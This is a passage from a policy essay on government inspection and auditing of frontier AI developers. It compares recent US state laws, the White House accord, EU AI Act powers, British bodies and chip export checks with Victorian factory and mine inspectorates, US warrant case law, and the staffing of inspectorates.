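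New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the state laws, lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common elements.

Illinois went further than California and New York in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds but adds a compulsory independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a yearly audit of the developer's compliance by a third party that the developer retains.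 The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

The Illinois audit does not cover whether a developer's framework is sufficient, a question Parliament let mine inspectors ask about mine rules in 1887. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) welcomes the Illinois law and describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". A developer with a vague framework may find the audit easier to pass than one that made precise promises, which gives developers a reason to be vague. Outsiders can at least criticise a vague framework if it is public.

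California enacted two more laws in September 2026, both about AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

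California has adopted two AI laws that, according to Xinhua, specify who may audit but leave other laws to specify who must be audited. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests instead that they place a new duty on developers. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would set its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

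A register may keep out unqualified auditors, but it does nothing for an auditor whom a developer refuses to let in.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord's promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed a timetable.

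*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

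The news site Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Each company hires its own auditor, so what the auditor may see depends on their contract.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the standards and may have to negotiate access without knowing what they will have to check. The coal mines inspectors of 1850 waited five years for their standards, but they already had a statutory right to enter the mines.

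The accord already covers six companies, so it could achieve something before Illinois requires its first audits in 2028. If the auditors' contracts give them real access, a later law could copy the terms. Publishing the contracts, with sensitive parts removed, would let outsiders check whether the contracts give that access.

A separate federal framework allows companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but they may decline (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The framework resulted from the executive order of June 2026, which the headline of NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* wrongly makes look like a power to demand models. President Biden's 2023 order had required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in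 office.

### Britain

The British government has tested frontier models for longer than most governments. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes before release. In 2024, for instance, it tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its American counterpart. The institute has no statutory power to demand a model, a document or a visit, so its access depends on staying on good terms with the companies it tests.

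In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had reintroduced his own bill in the House of Lords. It would require any business that develops AI to let accredited outsiders audit its "processes and systems", but it lacked government support.

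Older laws let British officials enter an AI company's offices for other reasons. The Information Commissioner can require a company to admit officials to check how it handles personal data. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which replaced most of the old factory legislation, inspectors can enter premises at any reasonable time, question people and demand "facilities and assistance". The inspector for an ordinary office usually comes from the local council.

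The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks created by their business. Applying that duty to what a chatbot tells a member of the public would be new, and a council inspector probably could not test a model. Britain therefore has both inspectors with a right of entry and technical experts, but they work for different organisations.

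### Officials who inspect for chips

American export-control officials visit data centres abroad to look for chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises it to inspect a buyer before granting a licence and to verify the goods after shipment. In these "end-use checks", officers confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be and that the buyer is using them as declared.

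Officers of the US Bureau of Industry and Security cannot enter a building abroad by force, so they rely on the host government to allow their checks. Under a policy of October 2022, the bureau can put a foreign company on a trade restriction list if the company's government keeps blocking a check. In 2024 the bureau also created a programme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, and applicants had to accept on-site reviews by American officials. Owners who want the chips therefore have a reason to admit the reviewers, even though American law places them under no general duty to do so.

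These checks are a poor substitute for an AI audit, because an officer who confirms the number and location of chips learns nothing about the model they are training. End-use checks also don't cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. However, the checks do show that governments can arrange physical inspections of data centres across borders when they control something the owner needs. Records from the checks could also help a future inspectorate find large computing sites, as compulsory notification did for factories from 1844.

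### The regimes compared

The table sorts each regime by its main power.

| Regime | Compulsory or voluntary | Documents or model | Remote or on site | Announced or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models (Articles 91–93) | Compulsory | Both, including weights | Remote, with no right of entry | Announced, with reasons and a deadline |
| EU: AI systems built on the developer's own model (Article 75a) | Compulsory | Records and the AI system | Either, but only premises in the EU | Can be unannounced |
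| EU: regulated products (2019 regulation) | Compulsory | Documents, products and embedded software | Both | Can be unannounced |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Compulsory | Documents | Remote | Announced, through fixed reporting duties |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Compulsory | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Depends on the audit's terms | Announced, once a year |
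| White House Accord | Voluntary | Depends on the auditor's contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| US testing before release | Voluntary | Model | Depends on the agreement | Announced, since the developer submits the model |
| British AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Mainly the model | Depends on the agreement | Announced |
| US chip checks abroad | A condition of trade, with the host government's cooperation | Neither: officers check the chips | On site | Usually arranged in advance |

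## When access is refused: penalties, warrants and courts

Section 32 of the *Factories Act 1833* made it an offence to "knowingly and wilfully obstruct" an inspector, with a fine of up to £10. Breaking the rules on child labour carried a fine of £1 to £20. A mill owner who had broken them could therefore save money by keeping the inspector out, depending on how serious the breach was and how easily the inspector could prove it by other means.

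### What refusal cost a mill owner

Suppose an owner expected a fine of F if the inspector came in and found the breach, and a fine of R for turning him away. If the inspector still had a chance p of proving the breach after being turned away, refusing cost the owner R + pF on average. This is less than F whenever R is less than (1 − p)F.

The worst offenders had the most to gain by refusing entry. At the maximum fines, the penalty for refusal (R) was £10 and the fine for a breach (F) was £20, so refusal was cheaper if the inspector had less than an even chance of proving the breach from outside. An owner guilty of two kinds of offence could owe £40, which made refusal cheaper if that chance was below three in four. But an owner who expected a fine of £5 had little reason to risk one of £10.

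Under section 43, an inspector could recover only one penalty a day for each kind of offence. An owner who overworked fifty children in a day owed one fine for all of them, which made it less costly to let the inspector in. If he turned the inspector away three times that day, he also owed at most £10. That was about 67 days' pay for a coal hewer, at the three shillings a day Maddison gives for one colliery in 1814, but not much for a mill owner.

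An inspector who could not get in could still gather evidence of the breach. He could order a constable to find him a room elsewhere, then summon the workers there and question them on oath. Anyone who stayed away or refused to give evidence could be jailed for up to two months without bail, although the inspector could release a witness who agreed to comply. The inspector could also hear the obstruction charge himself, and the Act allowed no appeal.

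These powers made refusal riskier for the owner, but they put much of the pressure on his workers. He could be fined at most £10 for barring the door to an inspector, while a spinner who refused to testify against him could go to jail.

### A longer list of offences

Section 3 of the *Factories Act 1844* spelled out what counted as obstruction. It was an offence to keep an inspector out of any part of a factory, to delay him knowingly, or to stop him from reading a register or certificate. It was also an offence for workers to refuse to answer his questions or to sign a declaration that their answers were true, and for anyone to hide, or try to hide, a child or other person from him. The section also protected sub-inspectors, whereas the 1833 offence had mentioned only inspectors.

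The Act treated anyone who did one of these things as "guilty of wilfully obstructing" the inspector. If a manager kept an inspector at the gate for twenty minutes while children left by the back, the inspector no longer had to argue that the delay amounted to obstruction, only show that the manager had delayed him knowingly. This mattered more now that inspectors had to convince a magistrate, because the same Act stopped them from trying cases themselves.

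Most of the list would apply to an AI company with few changes. A developer could delay issuing credentials, withhold a log, or hide an engineer or an unreleased model from the inspector. Section 3 did not list destroying a record separately, but an AI statute would need to because logs are easy to delete.

According to Maddison, section 6 of the 1850 mines Act allowed an owner or agent who "refused or neglected" to provide the means of inspection to be fined between £5 and £10 for each offence. The word "neglected" covered an owner who had nobody ready to work the winding engine, and the £5 minimum prevented magistrates from imposing a token fine.

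Maddison sees this penalty as part of a shift of power from owners to inspectors. The maximum was no higher than in 1833, but colliery owners had less reason to refuse access than mill owners, because an inspector who found a dangerous defect under the 1850 Act could only report it, first to the owner and then to the Secretary of State. F, as defined above, was therefore close to zero. It rose once Parliament imposed safety rules on collieries.

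### Owners who refused

Lord Londonderry had threatened to strand an inspector underground, but Tremenheere never tested the threat and relied on goodwill instead. After questioning someone, he let them read his notes, which he later used as the basis for his reports. In his private memoirs, which Maddison quotes, he recalled that many employers "were very suspicious" at first but became keen to show him improvements. Goodwill worked for an inspector who seldom threatened anyone with a penalty, but it would be a weak basis for investigating a company that expected the findings to harm it.

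Refusals by some later American owners are better documented because the disputes went to court. One dispute led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). Federal agents suspected a New York caterer of refilling liquor bottles to avoid tax. The company's president refused to unlock the storeroom without a warrant, so an agent broke the lock and the agents took the bottles.

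The law set a $500 penalty for refusing to admit such agents. The court held that by choosing this penalty Congress had ruled out forced entry without a warrant, and the caterer got the liquor back. The Chief Justice dissented, using much the same reasoning as the calculation above. He pointed out that $500 then bought four or five cases of spirits, and doubted that Congress had been "so naive" as to let a dealer choose between that fine and the certain discovery of a large illegal stock.

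The two sides agreed that Congress could have authorised forced entry but disagreed about whether it had. A legislature that wants inspectors to get past a locked door or a refused login should say so, because if it provides only a fine, a court may conclude that the fine is the only remedy.

Careless wording in a law can also make a fine unenforceable. The US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Alleged refusal to permit factory inspection* records that a court fined Ira Cardiff $300 for keeping inspectors out, but that an appeal court reversed the conviction and the Supreme Court agreed with the reversal. The conviction failed because the food and drug law let inspectors enter only with the owner's permission, but also made it a crime to withhold that permission.

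### When an American inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and the courts apply it to business premises as well as homes. On 11 September 1975 an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, visited a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about the firm. Nobody had, and the agency had picked the firm through its ordinary selection process. Barlow asked to see a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow refused to let him into the work area. Three months later a court ordered Barlow to admit the inspector. He refused again and sued.

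In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided, by five votes to three, with a business owner who had refused to admit an inspector. Congress had let inspectors enter almost any workplace in the country at reasonable times. The majority objected that this left officials in the field with "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. It said that if an owner refused entry, a judge should confirm that the inspection was lawful and followed a neutral plan before it went ahead, and that the owner should be able to see from the warrant what the inspection covered.

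The government argued that owners would use the delay to hide hazards. The court replied that an inspector could apply for a warrant ex parte (without telling the owner) and return unannounced. To get this administrative warrant, the inspector only had to show that the agency had chosen the firm under a reasonable general plan, such as one based on where people worked and how often the agency aimed to visit each area. The inspector did not need evidence that the firm had broken the law, as the police would for a criminal search.

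The U.S. Supreme Court treated mines differently. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it held that a federal inspector did not need a warrant to inspect the quarries of the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company. The inspector had gone there in July 1978 to see whether the company had corrected 25 earlier violations. After about an hour the company's president, Douglas Dewey, stopped the inspection and demanded a warrant.

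Federal law required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, and it set detailed safety standards. Mine owners therefore knew that inspectors would come and what they would look for, which gave them most of the protection of a warrant. The court also accepted Congress's view that owners could easily conceal hazards if warned.

Even so, mine inspectors could not force their way in. If an owner refused, the government had to ask a federal court for an injunction, and the owner could raise special privacy concerns at the hearing. In an earlier such case, a court had ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential. Waukesha also faced a $1,000 penalty for stopping the inspection.

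Dewey pointed out that quarries had no long tradition of regulation, since federal safety inspection of them had begun only in 1966. The court answered that if age decided the matter, "new or emerging industries" such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant, however dangerous they were. Justice Stewart objected that Congress could now call any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily and so take away its owners' constitutional protection. Advocates of warrantless AI inspection would have to rely on Congress having that power.

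### Could AI be a closely regulated industry?

American courts call trades like mining "closely regulated". In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, the U.S. Supreme Court set three conditions for inspecting such businesses without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice of what to expect and limiting the inspector's discretion over time, place and scope.

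New York had added the inspection power only in 1979, three years before the police visit. The U.S. Supreme Court still counted vehicle dismantling as closely regulated, because the state required a licence and detailed records. It also regarded dismantling as a new branch of the second-hand trade, which New York had regulated for at least 140 years. AI developers have no similar link to a long-regulated trade. The closest older industry is probably software, which has no tradition of official inspection.

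The U.S. Supreme Court took a narrower view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The court voted five to four to strike down the rule because an owner could not ask a neutral person to review the demand before facing punishment.

The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority replied that the court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. Unlike those industries, hotels were not "intrinsically dangerous", and most of the rules they followed applied to other businesses too. The court said that if such general rules were enough, almost any business would qualify, and it cited a brief from Google supporting the hotel owners. The legal commentator Rory Little,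 in *Opinion analysis*, read the decision as restricting the earlier doctrine.

On these tests, a court today would probably treat a frontier AI developer as an ordinary business. American developers do not need a licence to train a model, and no American statute provides for scheduled government inspections of them. A court would also have to decide whether building an AI model is intrinsically dangerous, which experts dispute.

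Congress could change this by passing a detailed regulatory scheme, though probably not with an inspection clause alone. In *Patel* the majority said that the city "wisely" had not argued that its own register rule made hotels closely regulated. A federal AI scheme would easily meet the first *Burger* test, since the government has a substantial interest in preventing the theft of weights or an AI-assisted attack. The second test is harder to meet, because in *Patel* the court rejected the claim that owners would falsify their registers if they could ask for a review. It reasoned that the police could get an ex parte warrant or guard the register in the meantime, and a developer would argue that the government could do the same with its logs.

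The specimen clause set out earlier would have trouble meeting the third test, because it lets an inspector enter "at any time" and examine "any matter" that appears to affect safety or security. The court objected to similar discretion in *Barlow's*. Congress could fix the number of visits and list the standards that inspectors check, as it did for mines. But the clause was worded broadly so that inspectors could pursue dangers nobody had foreseen, and a closed list would prevent that.

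A state legislature, unlike Congress, must also comply with its state's constitution. In 1992 New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state constitution, so an inspection power added to New York's RAISE Act might need a warrant procedure even if a federal court did not require one.

It would be safer to accept that inspectors need a warrant when a developer refuses access. Barlow could reasonably wonder why an inspector had picked his firm out of the millions that the workplace safety law covered. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an agency could plan to visit all of them every year and again before each major release, and a judge could easily find that plan neutral. For documents, *Patel* suggests a subpoena, which an official can issue on a simple form and the company can challenge before it faces a penalty.

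The American cases rule out copying the Victorian offence directly. Outside closely regulated industries, a legislature can punish an owner for turning away an inspector only if the inspector has a warrant.

### Britain: two inspectors with different powers

Section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets British health and safety inspectors enter premises without a warrant at any reasonable hour, or at any hour if they think the situation may be dangerous. Inspectors can bring a constable if they expect serious obstruction, order people to leave part of the premises undisturbed, and take samples and documents. Witnesses must answer questions and sign a declaration that their answers are true, as factory workers had to in 1844, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. Obstructing an inspector is a crime punishable by imprisonment or, in England and Wales, an unlimited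 fine.

In March 2018 Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, had to ask a judge for a warrant to access the systems of Cambridge Analytica. She was investigating whether the political consultancy had misused Facebook users' data, and on 7 March she had demanded access to its records. According to her office's statement in Legal IT Insider's *ICO seeks warrant to access Cambridge Analytica systems* (2018), the company did not respond by the deadline. The law firm A&O Shearman's *English judgment shines light on ICO investigation into Cambridge Analytica* gives a less one-sided account, based on the later judgment, in which the company offered some of the information and Denham found the offer inadequate.

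On 19 March Denham told Channel 4 News that she would apply for a warrant. Facebook had hired consultants to search Cambridge Analytica, but they stood down at her office's request, and the evidence stayed with the company. *Weekly Notes* (2018), from the law-report publisher ICLR, describes a "somewhat alarming delay" while the courts found a judge. The judge adjourned the hearing on Thursday 22 March and granted the warrant late on Friday. The Independent's *Cambridge Analytica* reports that a group of 18 people arrived at the offices within an hour.

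By then, sixteen days had passed since the demand and four since the television interview. The judge gave his reasons the following week in *The Information Commissioner's Office -v- SCL Elections Ltd* (Leonard, 2018), writing that he had reached his decision "without difficulty" by the end of the hearing. The legal question therefore accounted for little of the delay, most of which was spent on correspondence and getting the case heard.

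The law did not require all of that delay. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, the Commissioner normally had to give seven days' notice, show that the occupier had unreasonably refused access, and let the occupier speak at the hearing. But a judge could waive these steps if the case was urgent or if notice would defeat the purpose of the search. If Denham had applied without notice at the start, she might have got in sooner and by surprise. But the judge might also have rejected her application, because a company that had not yet refused anything could look cooperative.

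While the Commissioner waited, the minister responsible, Matt Hancock, said the government would consider strengthening her powers (Decision Marketing's *Govt mulls beefing up ICO as CA warrant is delayed*). The Data Protection Act 2018, which Parliament passed two months later, made it a crime to destroy or conceal information the Commissioner had demanded. It also allowed fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring her formal notices.

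The affair is a better argument against announcing a warrant in advance than against warrants altogether. An AI developer with four days' warning could delete logs, change who has access to the weights, or retire a model version it did not want inspected. If an on-call judge heard applications without notice to the developer, the developer would have hours at most, and the judge could still refuse an inspector who had no good reason to enter.

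### The EU's fines for withholding a model

The European Commission has no right of entry to inspect a general-purpose model, so it depends on fines to get access. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give it access to a model for an evaluation. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion.

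The same maximum applies to a developer that breaks its underlying duties, ignores a request for documents or sends misleading answers. This corrects a fault in the 1833 Act, which set the maximum for obstruction at half the maximum for the offence that the obstruction might conceal. If R equals F, refusing access never costs a developer less than a fine for the breach, however small the chance that the Commission will prove the breach by other means.

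Equal maximums don't guarantee equal fines, however. The Commission must keep each fine proportionate, and it may struggle to justify a large penalty for refusal when it doesn't know what the developer was hiding. The developer can also ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

The developer may also fear the evaluation more than the fine, because an evaluation could lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the model. If the model is the company's main product, that could cost far more than 3 per cent of turnover. The developer would then have the same incentive to refuse access as the liquor dealer whom the Chief Justice described in *Colonnade*, with a large stock behind the locked door. To remove that incentive, the Commission would need the power to restrict a model because the developer had refused access, without first proving that the model was dangerous.

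### Adding refusal to the specimen clause

The specimen clause set out earlier gives a developer duties but no penalty for ignoring them. Three further subsections could supply one:

> (7) It is an offence to refuse or knowingly delay an inspector's access to premises, systems or records, to conceal a person, record or model version from an inspector, or to alter or delete anything an inspector has asked to examine.

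> (8) The maximum fine for an offence under subsection (7) is the highest fine for any breach that the inspection could have revealed. While a refusal continues, the regulator may suspend the sale of the model concerned.

> (9) An inspector who is refused access, or expects to be, may apply to a judge for a warrant without notifying the developer. The judge must grant it if the inspection follows the regulator's published plan or if the inspector has reason to suspect a breach. The warrant may authorise the inspector to use reasonable force and to take control of an account or system. From the inspector's first request until the judge decides, the developer must preserve everything the inspector has asked to see.

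Subsection (7) follows the 1844 list and adds deletion. A company might refuse access to avoid the fine for the breach or the loss of the product, and subsection (8) addresses both reasons. Companies need a right to appeal the suspension quickly, since a regulator could otherwise use it to punish a company for a fair legal objection.

The last sentence of subsection (9) is based on *Patel*, where the court said police could guard a hotel register while they waited for a hearing. An American version would have to delay the penalties for refusal until the developer could put its objection to a judge, but the duty to preserve evidence could start at once. In Britain or another country whose courts accept entry without a warrant, the legislature could limit subsection (9) to cases where the inspector needs force, and apply the offence as soon as the developer refuses.

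## How many inspectors, who they are and which sites they choose

In 1852 six men were responsible for inspecting all the coal mines in Britain. Each had about 400 collieries, and Maddison concludes that none of them could have visited all of his within a year.

Four factory inspectors started work in 1833, and from 1843 Tremenheere was the only mines inspector. The government appointed four men under the 1850 Act. After what Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* calls a public "outcry", it soon added two more, one for England and one for Scotland. Shortly after the 1855 Act it raised the number to twelve.

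### How long a round of visits took

Few inspectors left a record of how many visits they made. One who did was James Baker, the inspector for South Staffordshire and Worcestershire. *‘Dancing in the halls of the rich’?* (2023), a study of the late Victorian mines inspectors, reports that he and his assistant made 278 inspections between them in 1878, or 139 each. At that rate, the time needed to see every site once is:

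years = number of sites ÷ (number of inspectors × 139)

The number of sites depends on whether one counts collieries or pits, because a colliery was a business that could have several pits. Taylor (2017) counts 201 pits in 100 collieries around Wigan in 1851. Joseph Dickinson, the inspector for Lancashire, reported 879 pits in his district in 1853. At the Wigan ratio of about two pits per colliery, these would have belonged to about 440 collieries, close to Maddison's average.

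The table assumes 2,400 collieries throughout, with two pits each.

| Period | Inspectors | Collieries per inspector | Years to visit every colliery | Years to visit every pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1843 | 1 | 2,400 | 17 | 35 |
| Start of the 1850 Act | 4 | 600 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 1852 | 6 | 400 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| After the 1855 Act | 12 | 200 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The real intervals between inspections were probably longer. Baker may not have gone down the pit on every visit, and a thorough examination of a large mine took several days. Inspectors also had to attend inquests and write reports, and Dunn complained in 1860 that they had no assistants or offices. In 1885 the miner J. M. Foster wrote that he had never seen an inspector in nearly twenty years of pit work.

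In 1852 a Commons committee asked for twelve inspectors with two sub-inspectors each, or 36 men. The government had twelve inspectors within about three years but gave them no assistants until 1873, and then only one each. With two inspectors for metal mines, the total was then 26. The staff numbered 39 in 1907 and 89 in 1914, according to a Home Office answer in Hansard (1919), though the question about 1914 also covered inspectors of quarries and horses.

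There are far fewer frontier AI developers than there were collieries, but their models change faster than mines did. A colliery could keep the same shafts and ventilation for years, while a developer may replace its main model several times in the three years an inspector in 1852 needed to visit every colliery in his district.

### Barristers, managers and scientists

Both miners and coal owners wanted inspectors who understood mining. Miners petitioned Parliament in 1847 for men "acquainted with colliery work". Owners feared that an outsider would demand impossible or expensive changes.

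Tremenheere was a barrister, not the kind of inspector either side had in mind. The historian Edward Welbourne accused him of relying on after-dinner conversation with owners. Maddison rejects this because Tremenheere's reports show he met the colliers at all the works he visited. His real limitation was his lack of technical knowledge. The men told him year after year that the ventilation was bad, and he passed the complaint on, but he could not have diagnosed the fault himself.

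All four of the men appointed under the 1850 Act had worked in the coal trade. Dunn had been a deputy manager under John Buddle, the northern owners' agent, and had then managed collieries for the Hetton Coal Company. This experience soon enabled the inspectors to correct Parliament on ventilation. The 1852 committee had declared unanimously that the steam jet, which drew air through a mine by blowing steam into a shaft, was the best and cheapest method. The inspectors ran their own experiments at Seaton Delaval, the colliery whose results had impressed the committee, and found that most of the draught came from the heat of the boiler fires and gas apparatus underground. Dunn reported that the jet could not compete with an ordinary furnace, and a second committee favoured the furnace in 1854.

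Industry experience seems to have been less useful in factory inspection. The first four factory inspectors got their posts through patronage, and a member of a workers' committee in Birstall, Yorkshire, dismissed three of them as "a briefless lawyer", "a broken down merchant" and "a poor aristocrat". But an official report of 1856, quoted by Cawood, found that people "already familiar with the factory system" had made the worst sub-inspectors. Sub-inspectors mostly had to establish children's ages and working hours, which took persistence and independence more than knowledge of spinning.

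AI oversight includes both technical assessment and investigation of people's conduct. Judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack takes machine-learning engineers and security specialists, many of whom have worked for a developer. Finding out whether a manager skipped a safety test takes investigators who can question witnesses and read internal messages. These investigators are easier to hire than the technical specialists, and few have ties to the industry.

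Technical knowledge can also come from outside the trade. After an explosion killed 95 people at Haswell Colliery in 1844, the government sent two scientists, Michael Faraday and Charles Lyell, who insisted on going underground. Faraday found he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder while someone was using a naked candle. The coal owners' committee dismissed much of their report on the ground that useful knowledge of mines "can only be gained by experience", although people with that experience had allowed the candle near the gunpowder.

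### Rules against conflicts of interest

The UK Parliament's clearest early rule on inspectors' backgrounds concerned railways. The Railway Regulation Act 1840 barred anyone from becoming an inspector who, within the past year, had been a director of a railway company or held "any Office of Trust or Profit" under one, which covered companies' engineers as well as their boards. This created a shortage of candidates, so the Board of Trade recruited from the army's Royal Engineers, who had technical training but no railway employer.

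For mine inspectors, the pressure was to require experience in the industry rather than to exclude it. A conference of coal owners in 1854 thought more inspectors unnecessary, but said that any new ones should have managed collieries for at least ten years. The miners wanted sub-inspectors they could speak to freely, chosen from the under-viewers, or junior managers. The Commons committee of 1854 settled on seven years' experience as a practical manager. It also wanted an examination in the sciences connected with mining, higher salaries and a ban on any outside business.

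The committee's terms covered an inspector's competence and present income, but not his loyalties. He would have spent his seven years in management working for coal owners, and the committee did not propose a gap between that job and inspecting. The plan for an examination did not settle doubts about competence either. In 1861, according to Hansard, an MP asked whether the newly appointed Baker had taken and passed a competitive examination.

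The factory inspectorate's early pay arrangements exposed its staff to influence from mill owners. Inspectors at first had to pay for their own travel and lodging out of a £1,000 salary, and they routinely stayed with mill owners, dined with them and borrowed their carriages. Their superintendents earned much less. One of them, Daniel Webster, became notorious for favouritism and persuaded the Home Secretary to transfer him twice. He came under Leonard Horner's supervision in 1839, and less than a year later Horner caught him taking money from mill owners. Horner had told his staff in 1837 never to accept a share of a fine. He later won them travel expenses, an allowance for nights away from home and admission to the government pension scheme, which made them less reliant on hospitality.

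An AI statute needs a rule on inspectors' shareholdings, which none of these Victorian schemes had, because engineers at AI companies receive much of their pay in shares. Someone who left a developer two years ago may still own a stake worth many times an inspector's salary. The 1840 rule covered offices but not shareholdings, so it would not have stopped that person from inspecting the company.

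A one-year ban on recent employees of any developer would also exclude the people with the most current knowledge. A narrower rule would bar inspectors only from inspecting their former employer, but they could then inspect its competitors, which carries its own risk. Selling their shares in the former employer removes most of the financial motive, and pairing each of these inspectors with a colleague from a different background would help reduce the remaining risk.

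### Whether mines inspectors favoured the owners

Miners thought inspectors were too close to mine owners and managers. In 1877, after an explosion killed at least 207 men at Blantyre in Scotland, the MP and former miner Alexander Macdonald told a public meeting that inspectors could not protect life by "dancing in the halls of the rich". He also claimed that miners who complained to an inspector soon lost their jobs because someone gave managers their names. Inspectors and managers belonged to the same engineering institutes, which did not admit workmen. In the early 1860s one inspector received a gold snuff box after a heated dispute with coal owners over safety rules.

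*'Dancing in the halls of the rich'?* takes its title from Macdonald's speech and tests the accusation. Two researchers read the inspectors' annual reports for every second year from 1870 to 1900. Each separately recorded whom the inspector had blamed for each fatal explosion, and then they worked through their disagreements.

| Type of explosion | Management wholly or partly to blame, all cases | Same, leaving out cases with no clear blame |
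|---|---|---|
| Gas or coal dust | 33% | 51% |
| Gas or coal dust, ten or more deaths | 68% | 84% |
| Blasting accidents | 4% | 7% |

Inspectors blamed management for two thirds of the worst disasters, which would be unlikely if they had been under the owners' influence. The study concludes that any bias was limited to smaller accidents, where inspectors could easily blame a careless workman and look no further. Blasting accidents usually killed one man, often the one handling the explosive, so some of the difference in blame may reflect a real difference in fault. The study does not try to establish who was really at fault.

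The figures also leave out the most important kind of favouritism, because they cover only what inspectors wrote after people had died, in reports that Parliament and the newspapers would read. An inspector who was too friendly with a manager would do most harm before an accident, by accepting an excuse or putting off a visit, and little of this would appear in a report. Inspectors also had a reason to be lenient besides personal sympathy, since the Home Office told them not to antagonise coal owners with prosecutions.

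This is a reason to record what AI inspectors see and let pass, as well as what they report. If a model later causes serious harm, a reviewer could check whether an inspector had noticed the problem and accepted the developer's assurances.

### Random visits or the inspector's judgement

An inspector who cannot visit every site has to choose, and a friendly or lazy one may choose badly. Choosing sites by lot prevents this, but it ignores what the inspector knows about where the problems are. Modern experiments give some idea of how well each method works.

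California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in high-hazard industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspection reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival. Random selection matters because inspectors normally go where accidents have just happened, and injuries at such places often fall afterwards anyway.

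The California study compares a random visit with no visit. An experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, comes closer to comparing a random visit with one that an official chose. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator and a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for about half of the plants, on condition that the extra visits went to plants at random.

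Compliance rose only slightly among the plants that received extra visits. These visits, assigned at random, found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own, and the regulator seldom punished anyone else. When officials chose which plants to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Using a model of the regulator's choices, the researchers estimated that visits chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment.

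The two results are compatible. Random inspection does some good, and informed choice can do more if the officials are honest and know their district. Foster, the miner who had never met an inspector, thought that not one miner in a hundred knew an inspector's address. Inspectors who heard so little from miners were poorly placed to choose which mines to visit.

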